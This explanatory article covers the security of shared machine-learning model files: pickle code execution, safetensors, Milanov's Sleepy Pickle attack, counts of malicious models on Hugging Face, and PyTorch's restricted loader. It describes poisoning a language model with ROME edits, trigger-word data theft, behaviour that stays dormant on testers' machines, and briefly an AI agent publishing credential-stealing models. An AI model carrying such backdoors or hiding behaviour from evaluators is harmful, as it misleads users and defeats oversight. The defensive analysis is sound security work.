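# Boyan Milanov on the security of shared machine-learning models and their files

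## Shared model files and pickle before June 2024

Boyan Milanov is a security researcher at the AI Now Institute who previously worked at Trail of Bits, an American security consultancy. In June 2024 Milanov argued that the machine-learning models people share online form a poorly secured supply chain, because the files that carry them can run code and even alter the model while it loads. The supply chain is the people, data, code, files and services a model passes through before it reaches its user. Many of the facts behind this argument were public well before 2024, and some are as old as pickle, the file format at the centre of the argument.

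### Pretrained models and hubs

A trained machine-learning model is mostly numbers. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number adjusted during training. Software keeps these weights in large arrays called tensors. ResNet18, an image classifier that is small by modern standards, has about 44 megabytes of weights, according to *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022). A pretrained model is one that someone has already trained and shared as files, which others use as they are or adapt to their own tasks.

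People download models because most of them lack the data and computing power to train one from scratch. Publishers benefit too, because they can release a finished model while keeping the training data and algorithms private, as Trail of Bits noted in its 2021 blog post *Never a dill moment*. But without the data, outsiders can't rerun the training and compare the result with the published file.

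A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 500,000 pretrained models by February 2024, according to *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) by the AI security company HiddenLayer. Some programming libraries download models automatically, so a user may never look at the files.

### How a pickle file runs code

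To share a model, its maker has to convert it from an object in a computer's memory into a file. Programmers call this serialization, and they call the reverse step deserialization. PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks, does both by default with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. A small virtual machine inside Python, which Trail of Bits calls the Pickle Machine, reads the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack. Most instructions do simple things, such as pushing a number onto the stack or adding an item to a list. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and Trail of Bits concedes that it might therefore seem harmless.

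Of pickle's roughly 70 instructions, four allow code execution, according to *Malice in Chains*, a 2024 conference talk by Janus, Bonner and Wickens. Three can import any Python class or module, and the fourth calls an imported function with arguments taken from the file. Pickle needs these instructions because it saves an object's data but only the name of its class, so the loader must find that class and call something to rebuild the object. But the loader can't distinguish a function that rebuilds a tensor from one that deletes a folder. Importing a module can also run code before any function is called. And although a pickle file can't contain the body of a function, it can contain text, which Python's built-in functions can execute as a program.

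Loading an untrusted pickle file means running an untrusted program with all of the user's access rights. The file can run hidden code and still return a working model, so a successful load is not evidence that the file is safe. This is a documented risk, not an overlooked bug. The warning at the top of Python's *pickle* documentation reads "Only unpickle data you trust", and a much older Python page, *Subclassing Unpicklers*, already included advice to be careful about where pickled data came from. Security people knew of the risk, but many people who trained and shared models did not, as Hugging Face and its partners admitted in 2023 when they explained why they wanted a different format.

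### Safetensors and its audit

Nicolas Patry developed the safetensors format at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* readme, the first eight bytes of a file contain the length of a header. The header, written in the text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the raw numbers. A program that reads the file checks the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling anything.

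Safetensors files are less flexible because they cannot contain custom code, so the software that loads them must already specify how the model's layers fit together. Users gained speed as well as safety. Hugging Face reports that the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors fell from ten minutes to 45 seconds. I suspect speed contributed as much to adoption as security did.

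The safety guarantee covers only loading. A safetensors file can still hold the weights of a model that someone deliberately trained to misbehave.

In March 2023, Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, Stability AI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one of undetermined severity. The most notable was that the library ignored extra data at the end of a file, so an attacker could build a file that was valid in two formats and that two programs could read as different models. Hugging Face fixed this, and by late April it had resolved nine of the ten findings. It had to undo its fix for the tenth, a minor point about empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them.

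The three organisations announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The title slightly overstates the audit's findings. Two consultants spent a week on the code and rated its memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak". The body of the announcement is more careful, saying that the auditors found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution and that nobody can prove that no flaws exist. The format joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

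### From warning to malicious files

Trail of Bits had warned about pickled models two years before the audit. In January 2021 its researchers wrote to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, an index of shared models. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings. They said that they vetted submissions for quality and usefulness but did not carefully audit the code or check who had published it, and that users were responsible for making sure a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits found this insufficient and made its concerns public.

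Along with the warning, Trail of Bits released Fickling, an open-source tool for analysing, editing and checking pickle files. Fickling uses its own version of the Pickle Machine to work out what a file's instructions would do without carrying them out, and prints the equivalent Python program. It can also insert code into a pickle file. Trail of Bits used this feature to build a demonstration model that sent the files in the user's current folder to a remote server when loaded. The same post mentions that inserted code could, more subtly, change the model itself during loading, depending on the time of day or the machine's location. Milanov's 2024 Sleepy Pickle attack grew from this idea of changing a model as it loads.

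All of that was laboratory work, but in December 2022 HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickle files that had appeared in public repositories in January, July and November of that year. Each enabled the use of a remote-control tool (Cobalt Strike, Mythic or Metasploit) that both hired security testers and criminals use. HiddenLayer could not confirm that anyone had used the files in a real attack, but it argued that they were not research or authorised testing, because other malware had contacted the same internet addresses.

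That inference is reasonable, but the files are weaker evidence about models than the headline suggests. The instruction listings that HiddenLayer printed contain a script and a command to run it, but no weights, and one of the files had the name of a website icon. The files show that attackers had noticed that pickle could deliver malware, but not that anyone had slipped code into a working model and waited for data scientists to download it.

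In February 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a report by the software supply-chain company JFrog, put the number of Hugging Face models with harmful payloads at around 100. JFrog's researchers were scanning new uploads several times a day, and PyTorch files made up the largest group. According to the report, most of the payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code would run, for instance by opening the calculator. JFrog told a reporter that ten were "truly malicious", meaning that they compromised the user's security when loaded, according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*.

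Even the model JFrog examined most closely is hard to classify as research or an attack. It gave a remote party control of any machine that loaded it. The address it contacted belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggests a researcher, and a near-copy under another account carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection dropped after a day. But users reported that another model from the second account had a dangerous payload, and JFrog took this to mean that they had been victims. Hugging Face blocked that model after the complaints.

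### The weakness in the conversion service

The same month, a flaw was reported in the service Hugging Face ran to move its users off pickle by converting PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone could name a public repository, and an official bot would convert the model and propose the new file to the repository's owner. But the service had to load a pickle file to convert it, and it did so without restrictions.

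HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model submitted for conversion could run code inside the service. An attacker could then have stolen the bot's credentials and proposed changes to any repository on the site under an official name. The researchers also concluded that an attacker could take over the running service and tamper with every model it converted afterwards. A user who requested a safer file could then receive a safetensors file that ran no code when loaded but contained weights the attacker had altered.

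HiddenLayer ran code on the live service and got it to contact an outside server. It tested the lasting takeover only on an imitation it had built, and it did not leak the bot's credentials or find a compromised model. It also showed how far people trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. Among the ten most downloaded models from each of the two companies, those with accepted changes from the bot together had more than 16 million downloads in a month.

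In 2023, the auditors had already found that the conversion script could run code from the files it converted. Dahlgren and colleagues left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether the hub was using the script. They recommended adding a warning in the short term and restricting loading or removing the script in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The prompt protects someone who runs the script by hand, but not a server that runs it automatically on strangers' files.

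### Defences in early 2024

Hugging Face's main protection was a denylist scanner, which flags files that contain anything on a list of known dangers. It reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them, extracts the names of everything the file would import, and highlights the suspicious ones on the model's page. Picklescan, which Matthieu Maitre started and Hugging Face helped develop in partnership with Microsoft, works on the same principle, as does ModelScan. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes both as checking for dangerous imports.

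Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that the company kept its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. It calls the scan "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. Hugging Face still expressed some confidence that malicious code would always leave a visible trace among the imports. By February 2024, JFrog had uploaded a test model that could run arbitrary code and drew no warning, which made that position hard to maintain. Users could also still download flagged files. The page also suggests the opposite design, an allowlist, which treats every import as dangerous unless it is explicitly permitted. An allowlist can catch attacks that nobody anticipated, though it will also flag harmless files that use something unusual.

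A restricted loader reads pickle files but permits only certain operations during loading. PyTorch had one, its weights-only mode, by version 1.13.1. The developers wrote in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* that they intended it to address arbitrary code execution. The loader accepts tensors and a few basic types such as numbers, strings and lists. When a file refers to a function by name, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* looks the name up in a fixed table instead of importing it. In early 2024 users still had to turn this mode on themselves. It became the default in version 2.6, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Some older files hold a whole model object instead of just weights, and PyTorch recommends the unrestricted mode for those.

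In March 2024, Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* called restricted loaders "not a foolproof solution" and advised people to stop using pickle altogether. It gave no example of a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, so the firm's objection at that point was a general distrust of the approach, which it had held since 2021.

Moving away from pickle meant adopting safetensors, which was voluntary. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load language models, had saved models in safetensors by default since November 2023. It also loaded a safetensors file by preference where one existed, so users didn't have to choose when a model came in both formats. This preference made no difference when a publisher had uploaded only a pickle file, and in March 2024 Trail of Bits still described the use of pickle in machine learning as widespread.

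## Milanov's argument of June 2024

Milanov led software audits and taught reverse engineering at the security company Quarkslab, then worked at Trail of Bits as a senior security engineer specialising in AI systems. He is now at the AI Now Institute, where he studies the risks of generative AI in defence and critical infrastructure. The institute says he has worked with organisations including DARPA (the American military's research agency) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Safety Institute.

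Milanov set out his argument in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a two-part Trail of Bits blog post. Its main example is an attack he named Sleepy Pickle, in which a malicious pickle file alters a model in memory as it loads. Suha Hussain, one of the auditors of safetensors, contributed to the first version, and an intern, Lucas Gen, adapted it to language models.

### From an unsafe file to an altered model

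Milanov started from the problem that an attacker can use a pickled model to run code but knows little about the computer it will run on. Crashing a program there is fairly easy. Stealing data or damaging the system is harder, because a sandbox (a closed-off environment for untrusted programs), limited privileges or a firewall may prevent it.

However, the malicious code can reach the model, because both run in the same process (the same running program) and share its memory. The code can change the model's weights, and so change what the model has learned. Or it can leave the weights alone and replace the functions around them, such as the one that takes a user's text and returns the answer. Python lets a running program replace its own functions, so this takes no special access.

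These changes are also hard to detect. Sleepy Pickle changes a model's weights only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the publisher's original would reveal nothing. Milanov wrote that the exploit leaves no trace on the disk, which is too strong, because the malicious code has to be in a file somewhere. The second part of the Trail of Bits post says more accurately that it leaves no trace outside the infected pickle file. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would change if even one instruction were added to that file. Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl / pytorch_model.bin*, the download page for a well-known language model, includes one. A user with the genuine checksum could therefore spot a doctored copy, though the check doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

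According to Milanov, a malicious pickle file that isn't a model can still corrupt a model if the two are loaded together, even though the model's own file matches the original exactly. He therefore warned that an attacker who controls any pickle file in an organisation's supply chain can attack its models, and through them its users. The files have to be loaded together because a pickle file that a separate program opens on another machine has no direct way into the model's memory. Milanov's post doesn't describe a test of an attack from a separate file. In at least the first two of its three demonstrations, the malicious code was in the model's own file.

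Milanov concluded that organisations have to assess the security of their models and of the underlying software together. Separate assessments could miss Sleepy Pickle. A team that looks for break-ins doesn't usually check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. A team that tests the chatbot may use a machine where the malicious code stays dormant, since the code can check the date, the time zone or the system before it acts. By contrast, *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickled models safely, treats the manipulation of stored weights as "orthogonal" and leaves it to other layers of defence. That is reasonable for a single-purpose tool, but an organisation that depends on a model still needs to assess both.

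### Three demonstrations

In the first demonstration, Milanov altered GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, so that it would tell users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The malicious code checked the computer's time zone to determine whether to make the change. He prepared the new weights with a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing one fact stored in a model.

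ROME began as a way to study where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL unfinished sentences, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject, which usually made it lose the answer, then restored the original internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 factual statements, they found that influence on the answer was unexpectedly concentrated in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the end of the subject's name.

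The method treats a weight matrix in one of those layers as a lookup table. The input, called the key *k*, is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the output, called the value *v*, is a list that represents what the model has stored about it. For example, ROME computes the key for the Space Needle and then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". It then replaces the matrix *W* with a new matrix *Ŵ* for which *Ŵk* = *v*, while keeping the outputs for all other keys as close as possible to what they were. The difference between the two matrices is the product of one column and one row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. An edit to GPT-2-XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

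Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, GPT-2-XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The edits did little damage to related facts. For similar subjects, the right answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. ROME changes one fact at a time, in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use this kind of editing to add misinformation to a model. Researchers still often use ROME with GPT-2-XL, and *CounterMoral* (2026) used them to study edits to models' moral judgements.

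Milanov published no such measurements for the bleach edit, and reported only that the method kept the model's other knowledge intact. Four months later, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They tested a similar edit with 1,025 false biomedical statements, changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The false claims also appeared in its answers to rephrased questions, and its general performance stayed the same, so routine tests would probably have missed the change. The researchers also altered Llama-3 8B, a much newer model than GPT-2-XL, with false statements linked to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The altered model's answers differed from the original model's 36% of the time.

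Milanov also reported that the addition to the pickle file could be less than 0.1% of the file's size. At four bytes each, 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes, and the file on Hugging Face is 6.43 gigabytes, so 0.1% is about 6.4 megabytes. This is plenty of room for a program and a small change to the weights, and few users would notice the difference in a download that large. But the percentage is low largely because language models are so big. The same 6.4 megabytes would add roughly 15% to ResNet18, the image classifier with 44 megabytes of weights.

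The second demonstration left the model's weights unchanged but altered the function that runs the model so that it recorded the private text users submitted. When someone submitted a document containing a secret trigger word, the model's output included everything the function had collected. Milanov had in mind the services that businesses use to summarise documents and meeting recordings. A firewall would not stop the theft, because the data leave through the service's public interface as part of an ordinary answer. The attack would work only if the attacker could also use the service and shared the same running copy of the model with the victims.

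In the third demonstration, Milanov used the same approach to make a summariser add malicious links to its summaries. A more elaborate version could match each link to the web page the user was reading. The attack harms the summariser's users, who tend to trust its output. The company that runs it may see nothing wrong with its own systems.

Only the first demonstration changes what a model has learned. In the other two, the malicious code would work just as well around a translation program or a search engine, so they are ordinary software tampering that happens to involve a model. That doesn't make them less harmful, but it means inspecting the weights, even in memory, would not reveal them.

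### Sticky Pickle and the advice to users

The second part of the Trail of Bits post introduced Sticky Pickle, a variant that persists when a user adapts the compromised model and saves it as a new pickle file. It is also hard for file scanners and human readers to recognise.

Milanov's main advice was to use only models from trusted organisations and to replace pickle with safer formats such as safetensors. Using only trusted organisations gives less protection than it seems to, because a supply-chain attack often reaches people through a source they already trust.

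His advice on scanning is less clear. Part 1 calls scanning and restricted loaders "ineffective defenses" that dedicated attackers can get around. Part 2 concedes that the major machine-learning frameworks will take a long time to move away from pickle, and advises anyone who must use it to scan the files with Fickling, Trail of Bits' own tool. The two positions are compatible if scanning is a last resort that catches careless attackers. But Milanov didn't report how Fickling performed against Sticky Pickle, the obvious test. By 2025 he was evidently more hopeful about scanning, because Trail of Bits lists a new allowlist scanner for Fickling among his publications.

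He offered less support for dismissing restricted loaders. Neither part of the post shows an attack that gets past one. All three demonstrations depend on running custom code, which PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked if it worked as designed.

### An attacker who can already run code

Milanov argues that an attacker who can run code on a company's computer may still have reason to tamper with its chatbot. Other attacks may be more attractive, such as stealing passwords, copying customer records or encrypting the disks for ransom, but sandboxes and network controls often prevent them while leaving the model exposed. A company can cut a model off from the internet and from its other systems, but it can't block the model's answers without making the service useless.

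This is convincing for a well-defended service with many users, but much less so for a researcher's laptop with saved passwords and an open internet connection, where the attacker doesn't need to go through the model.

Known attackers have mostly targeted computers rather than models. The malicious pickle files that HiddenLayer found in 2022 were meant to give someone remote control of a machine. The security company ReversingLabs later found three packages on the Python Package Index, a public collection of Python software, that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. They contained a PyTorch model whose hidden code collected information about the user's machine. In 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face and then collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. ThreatRoundup's *An AI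 Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing credential-stealing "models" on Hugging Face. One of them had no weights, so there was no model to corrupt.

This suggests that many targets are still easy, but it doesn't refute Milanov, who was describing what attackers could do when the easier targets are closed to them.

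### Harmful weights without harmful code

Safetensors would have stopped all three demonstrations as Milanov built them, since each relied on code in a pickle file, but it would not stop someone from publishing a model whose weights are already harmful. David Brauchler, a security consultant at NCC Group, made this point in Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*. He agreed with Milanov that the technique could let malicious behaviour go unnoticed for longer, but said a company cannot tell from a safe format whether it can trust the people who made the model. He wanted companies to design their systems so that a misbehaving model could not hurt users or reach anything valuable.

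For companies determined to use pickled models, Brauchler suggested converting them to safetensors inside a sandbox, though he called this a "Band-Aid". Against Sleepy Pickle, it would be only a partial fix. Conversion would remove the altered functions in the data-theft and phishing demonstrations, because safetensors files can't store functions. But a converter that loads pickle files without restrictions, as Hugging Face's did, could save the bleach advice permanently in the new file.

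An attacker can also tamper with a model without using pickle's code, as an experiment from July 2023 had already shown. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. That result is less alarming than they made it sound, because a toxicity test isn't designed to catch a false answer about the moon landing. Their company, Mithril Security, was also about to launch a product for proving where models come from. Still, they had put a model with a planted falsehood on a public hub, and Hugging Face disabled it only after they had announced what it was.

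PoisonGPT also weakens one of the advantages Milanov claimed for Sleepy Pickle. He argued that anyone who uploads an openly malicious model has to expose the malicious code to people who might read it. This is true of attacks that change the functions around a model, but PoisonGPT had no malicious code to expose. For planting a false fact, Sleepy Pickle's remaining advantages are that it can act only on chosen machines and can reach a model through another file. Milanov acknowledged that attackers have routes other than pickle, and harmful weights are a good reason to accept his broader conclusion even if pickle disappears.

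### Real use since 2024

The post includes working demonstrations but reports no success rates or victims. The press coverage added no independent tests. The Hacker News, a security news site, mostly repeated Milanov's claims and included Hugging Face's advice at the time to load models from trusted publishers and rely on signed changes.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a real attack using Sleepy Pickle or Sticky Pickle. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. A company whose model occasionally gave bad advice in one time zone might mistake the bad advice for the model's ordinary errors.

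The closest known case to Milanov's summariser came to light on 27 November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the files carried a hidden program for taking over Windows computers, and the attacker later changed them so that the model's replies included the command to unpack it. As with the summariser, the attacker used the model's answers to reach the people reading them. But the files were in GGUF, a format for running language models locally, and the attacker used the template that prepares each prompt, not pickle code or altered weights. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the command.

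## Malicious models and safer loading, from mid-2024 to 2025

Individual cases can't show how common malicious models are. In the autumn of 2024, two groups of researchers published attempts to count them on Hugging Face.

### Two counts of malicious models

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) made the larger count in *Models Are Codes*. Most of them worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and they partnered with the financial company Ant Group, which keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. They ran their detection system, MalHug, on that copy for more than three months, covering 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets.

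MalHug extracts suspicious code from a model file without running it, partly using Fickling, and then traces what the code does with data. Legitimate programs often read details of the user's system or open network connections, but sending those details to an unknown server is probably data theft. Tools that only look for dangerous function names can't make this distinction. One general-purpose Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe accounted for 91.2% of the suspicious calls, and the researchers found no malicious use of it.

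They identified 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 were pickle-type files and 15 were models for Keras, another machine-learning framework, that used a kind of layer that can contain arbitrary code. They also found nine malicious scripts attached to datasets, including one that stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. Hugging Face's software ran such scripts automatically when someone loaded the dataset, though the company planned to require the user's permission first.

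Some of the 91 models were researchers' experiments, including ten from a single account that labelled them as research and warned people not to download them. Those ten still connected to outside servers. Zhao and colleagues cite both parts of Milanov's post, partly as evidence that attackers can disguise malicious code as a normal part of a model. But they mainly found remote control and theft of information, rather than changes to a model's weights or answers.

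*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) began with the 4,023 most downloaded repositories as of March 2024. These held 22,834 model files, 59% of them in formats the researchers call unsafe. Their broad definition includes ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and NumPy's array format, both of which Zhao and colleagues class as safe from code injection. PyTorch and other pickle-based files make up about 38% of all the model files.

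The researchers then added a harmless test payload to their own copies of 10,528 files. It ran in 96% of them, and most of the failures came from missing software. A success rate close to 100% is expected for pickle files, because anyone who can rewrite one can make it run code. In the ONNX files, the payload ran only because the researchers executed it as a separate step, which an attacker would have to trick a victim into doing.

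Casey and colleagues also compared their results with Hugging Face's scanner, which had flagged 38% of the 13,466 files in unsafe formats. They used the scanner's labels on the published originals, not on their infected copies, so the 38% is not a detection rate. More than half of the 8,329 unflagged files were in formats the scanner didn't cover. It had flagged about 60% of the pickle-based files. They also state that the test attack worked on all 8,329 unflagged files, which can't be right, because 2,938 of them were in two formats they hadn't attacked.

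Finally, they loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Fourteen of them, about one in 930, were malicious. Nine gave an outsider access to the machine, and the other five did little more than open a web browser, list files or print a message. The rate of malicious models was roughly eight times what Zhao and colleagues found, though the two groups used different samples and methods.

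In February 2025, ReversingLabs announced that it had found two more models on Hugging Face that opened remote access to the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both. ReversingLabs had reported them on 20 January, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner, according to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks. ReversingLabs sells scanning software and used the announcement to promote it, but conceded that the models looked like proofs of concept.

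These counts give a rough minimum for the malicious code that existing tools can recognise. The true number could be much higher. In a later test, Casey and colleagues' tool missed 40 of 84 known malicious models. Trends are even harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues found the most malicious uploads in the first half of 2024 and took this as a sign of escalation, but Hugging Face was growing quickly, and a scan in mid-2024 would have missed older malicious models that had already been deleted.

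None of the counts measures harm. A malicious model that nobody downloaded counts as much as a popular one, and the researchers didn't know who had loaded the files or what happened afterwards. Measuring harm would require reports from victims or records from their machines.

### PyTorch's new default

On 29 January 2025, PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6, which made weights-only mode the default. It called this an important security improvement and warned that the change would break compatibility.

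The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* what would and wouldn't load. A file that holds only a model's named tensors should load as before. A file that holds a whole model object now fails unless the user switches the protection off. To load NumPy arrays or customised tensors, the user must approve particular functions or classes, which the error message should help identify. This keeps many older files usable, but users must judge whether unfamiliar code is safe, and some will presumably approve whatever the error message names.

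PyTorch began warning users about the change in version 2.4, which came out the month after Milanov's post. No organisation is publicly known to have credited him with a change to its loading defaults, and the post by mikaylagawarecki doesn't mention him. That post's recent example of the danger is an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who attacked the training of models on a large computer cluster, partly by putting malicious code in saved copies of models. The case fits Milanov's argument in one respect, since the intern targeted the development of models and not just the computers.

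The restricted loader could also be exploited. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with weights-only mode on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, which became public in April 2025, eleven weeks after that release. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and shows that it was not on the American government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

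A second flaw in weights-only mode followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, and rates the severity at 8.8. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using the flaw as of 30 January. Fixes can be slow to reach users. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a popular version of Linux, as vulnerable.

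In March 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) recorded another flaw, in PyTorch's loader for pt2 files rather than in weights-only mode. An attacker needed local access to the machine to exploit it. PyTorch's developers had not responded when the entry was published.

These flaws partly vindicate Milanov, who dismissed restricted loaders in 2024 without showing an attack on one. The first flaw was already in PyTorch when he wrote. However, an update can fix a flaw in a restricted loader, which isn't true of pickle's design. A user with an up-to-date PyTorch is much safer with the new default than with the old one.

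### PickleBall and the files PyTorch refuses

The default's benefit depends on how many models people can load with it. *PickleBall*, a paper from Columbia University and several other institutions, surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these contained a pickle model, and people downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month.

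That figure overstates how often people load pickle. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which Hugging Face's transformers library loads by preference. The other roughly 400 million were from repositories that had pickle models but no safetensors version. Such repositories made up 21% of those surveyed and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

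The researchers then checked the most popular pickle-only repositories against PyTorch's list of permitted functions. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that weights-only mode would not load. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

One of the refused models picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. It needs flair, a language-processing library whose developers turned weights-only mode off so that their models would load. Flair users therefore get unrestricted loading without choosing it. Hugging Face's scanner marks the model's imports as suspicious, but to establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read its operations and flair's source code, which few users would do for every download.

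Their tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which classes and functions the library's models need, which took a median of 14 seconds. It then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and permits only those items. Because the analysis sometimes misses items that a model contains, PickleBall replaces each unknown item with an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if, for example, its file includes leftover training records that the user doesn't need.

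The researchers tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face and the researchers made the other two. They ran three existing tools on the same files:

| Tool | Malicious models caught or blocked, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| Casey and colleagues' tool | 44 | 0 |
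| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall therefore loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for weights-only mode, and neither let a malicious model run its code. The researchers deliberately chose libraries that add their own features to PyTorch's or transformers' models, so weights-only mode did worse than it would on typical downloads. In their wider survey, weights-only mode would have accepted every model in about 85% of pickle-only repositories.

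PickleBall's results also varied widely by library. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, none of which weights-only mode could load, but only 19 of 63 models from two versions of YOLO, a popular image-recognition system. YOLO accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly, so an ordinary user couldn't yet apply it to whatever library they chose.

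PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but that doesn't show it would stop an attack designed with its rules in mind. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. They designed PickleBall to stop malicious files from replacing a model's functions with forbidden ones that run later. Milanov used a similar technique in his data-theft and phishing demonstrations, but the researchers don't report testing PickleBall against Sleepy Pickle.

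### Why pickle persists

In 2024, Milanov advised moving to formats such as safetensors. Casey and colleagues found that developers had begun to do this, with 41% of the model files in their sample already in safetensors. But they argued that technical limits make the format less practical for many developers. It does not store custom objects or the state of an unfinished training run, and some older software needs the older formats. They called for new formats that are safe but can store more.

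The need to save custom objects is a stronger reason to use pickle when developing a model than when publishing one. Someone who pauses training may need to save everything, but someone who downloads a finished language model usually needs only the weights. Casey and colleagues observe that developers mainly want to store weights. Old files are harder to deal with, because somebody has to convert each one and check that it still works, and the original publisher may have lost interest.

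*PickleBall* predicts that the formats will coexist, with pickle used for flexibility, safetensors for security and GGUF for running models efficiently. The publishers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, all prominent language models, released them in safetensors. But some people who adapted these models and shared the results included an extra pickle file with the training settings. Milanov's warning about malicious pickle files loaded alongside a model is relevant here, because converting the weights to a safer format doesn't help much if the user also opens an unsafe file that came with them.

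PyTorch has also made safetensors easier to use for large training runs. According to its release notes, version 2.8 added safetensors support to the system that saves models spread across many machines. This reduces the need for pickle in new models but doesn't convert old ones.

### Signatures, bills of materials and Datasig

A safe format can't show who made a model or what went into it. Cryptographic signing can show who made it. The publisher computes a checksum of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The user then recomputes the checksum and checks it against the signature. An unsigned checksum gives less protection, because an attacker who controls the download page could replace it along with the model. Forging a signature would require the publisher's key or control of the publisher's account.

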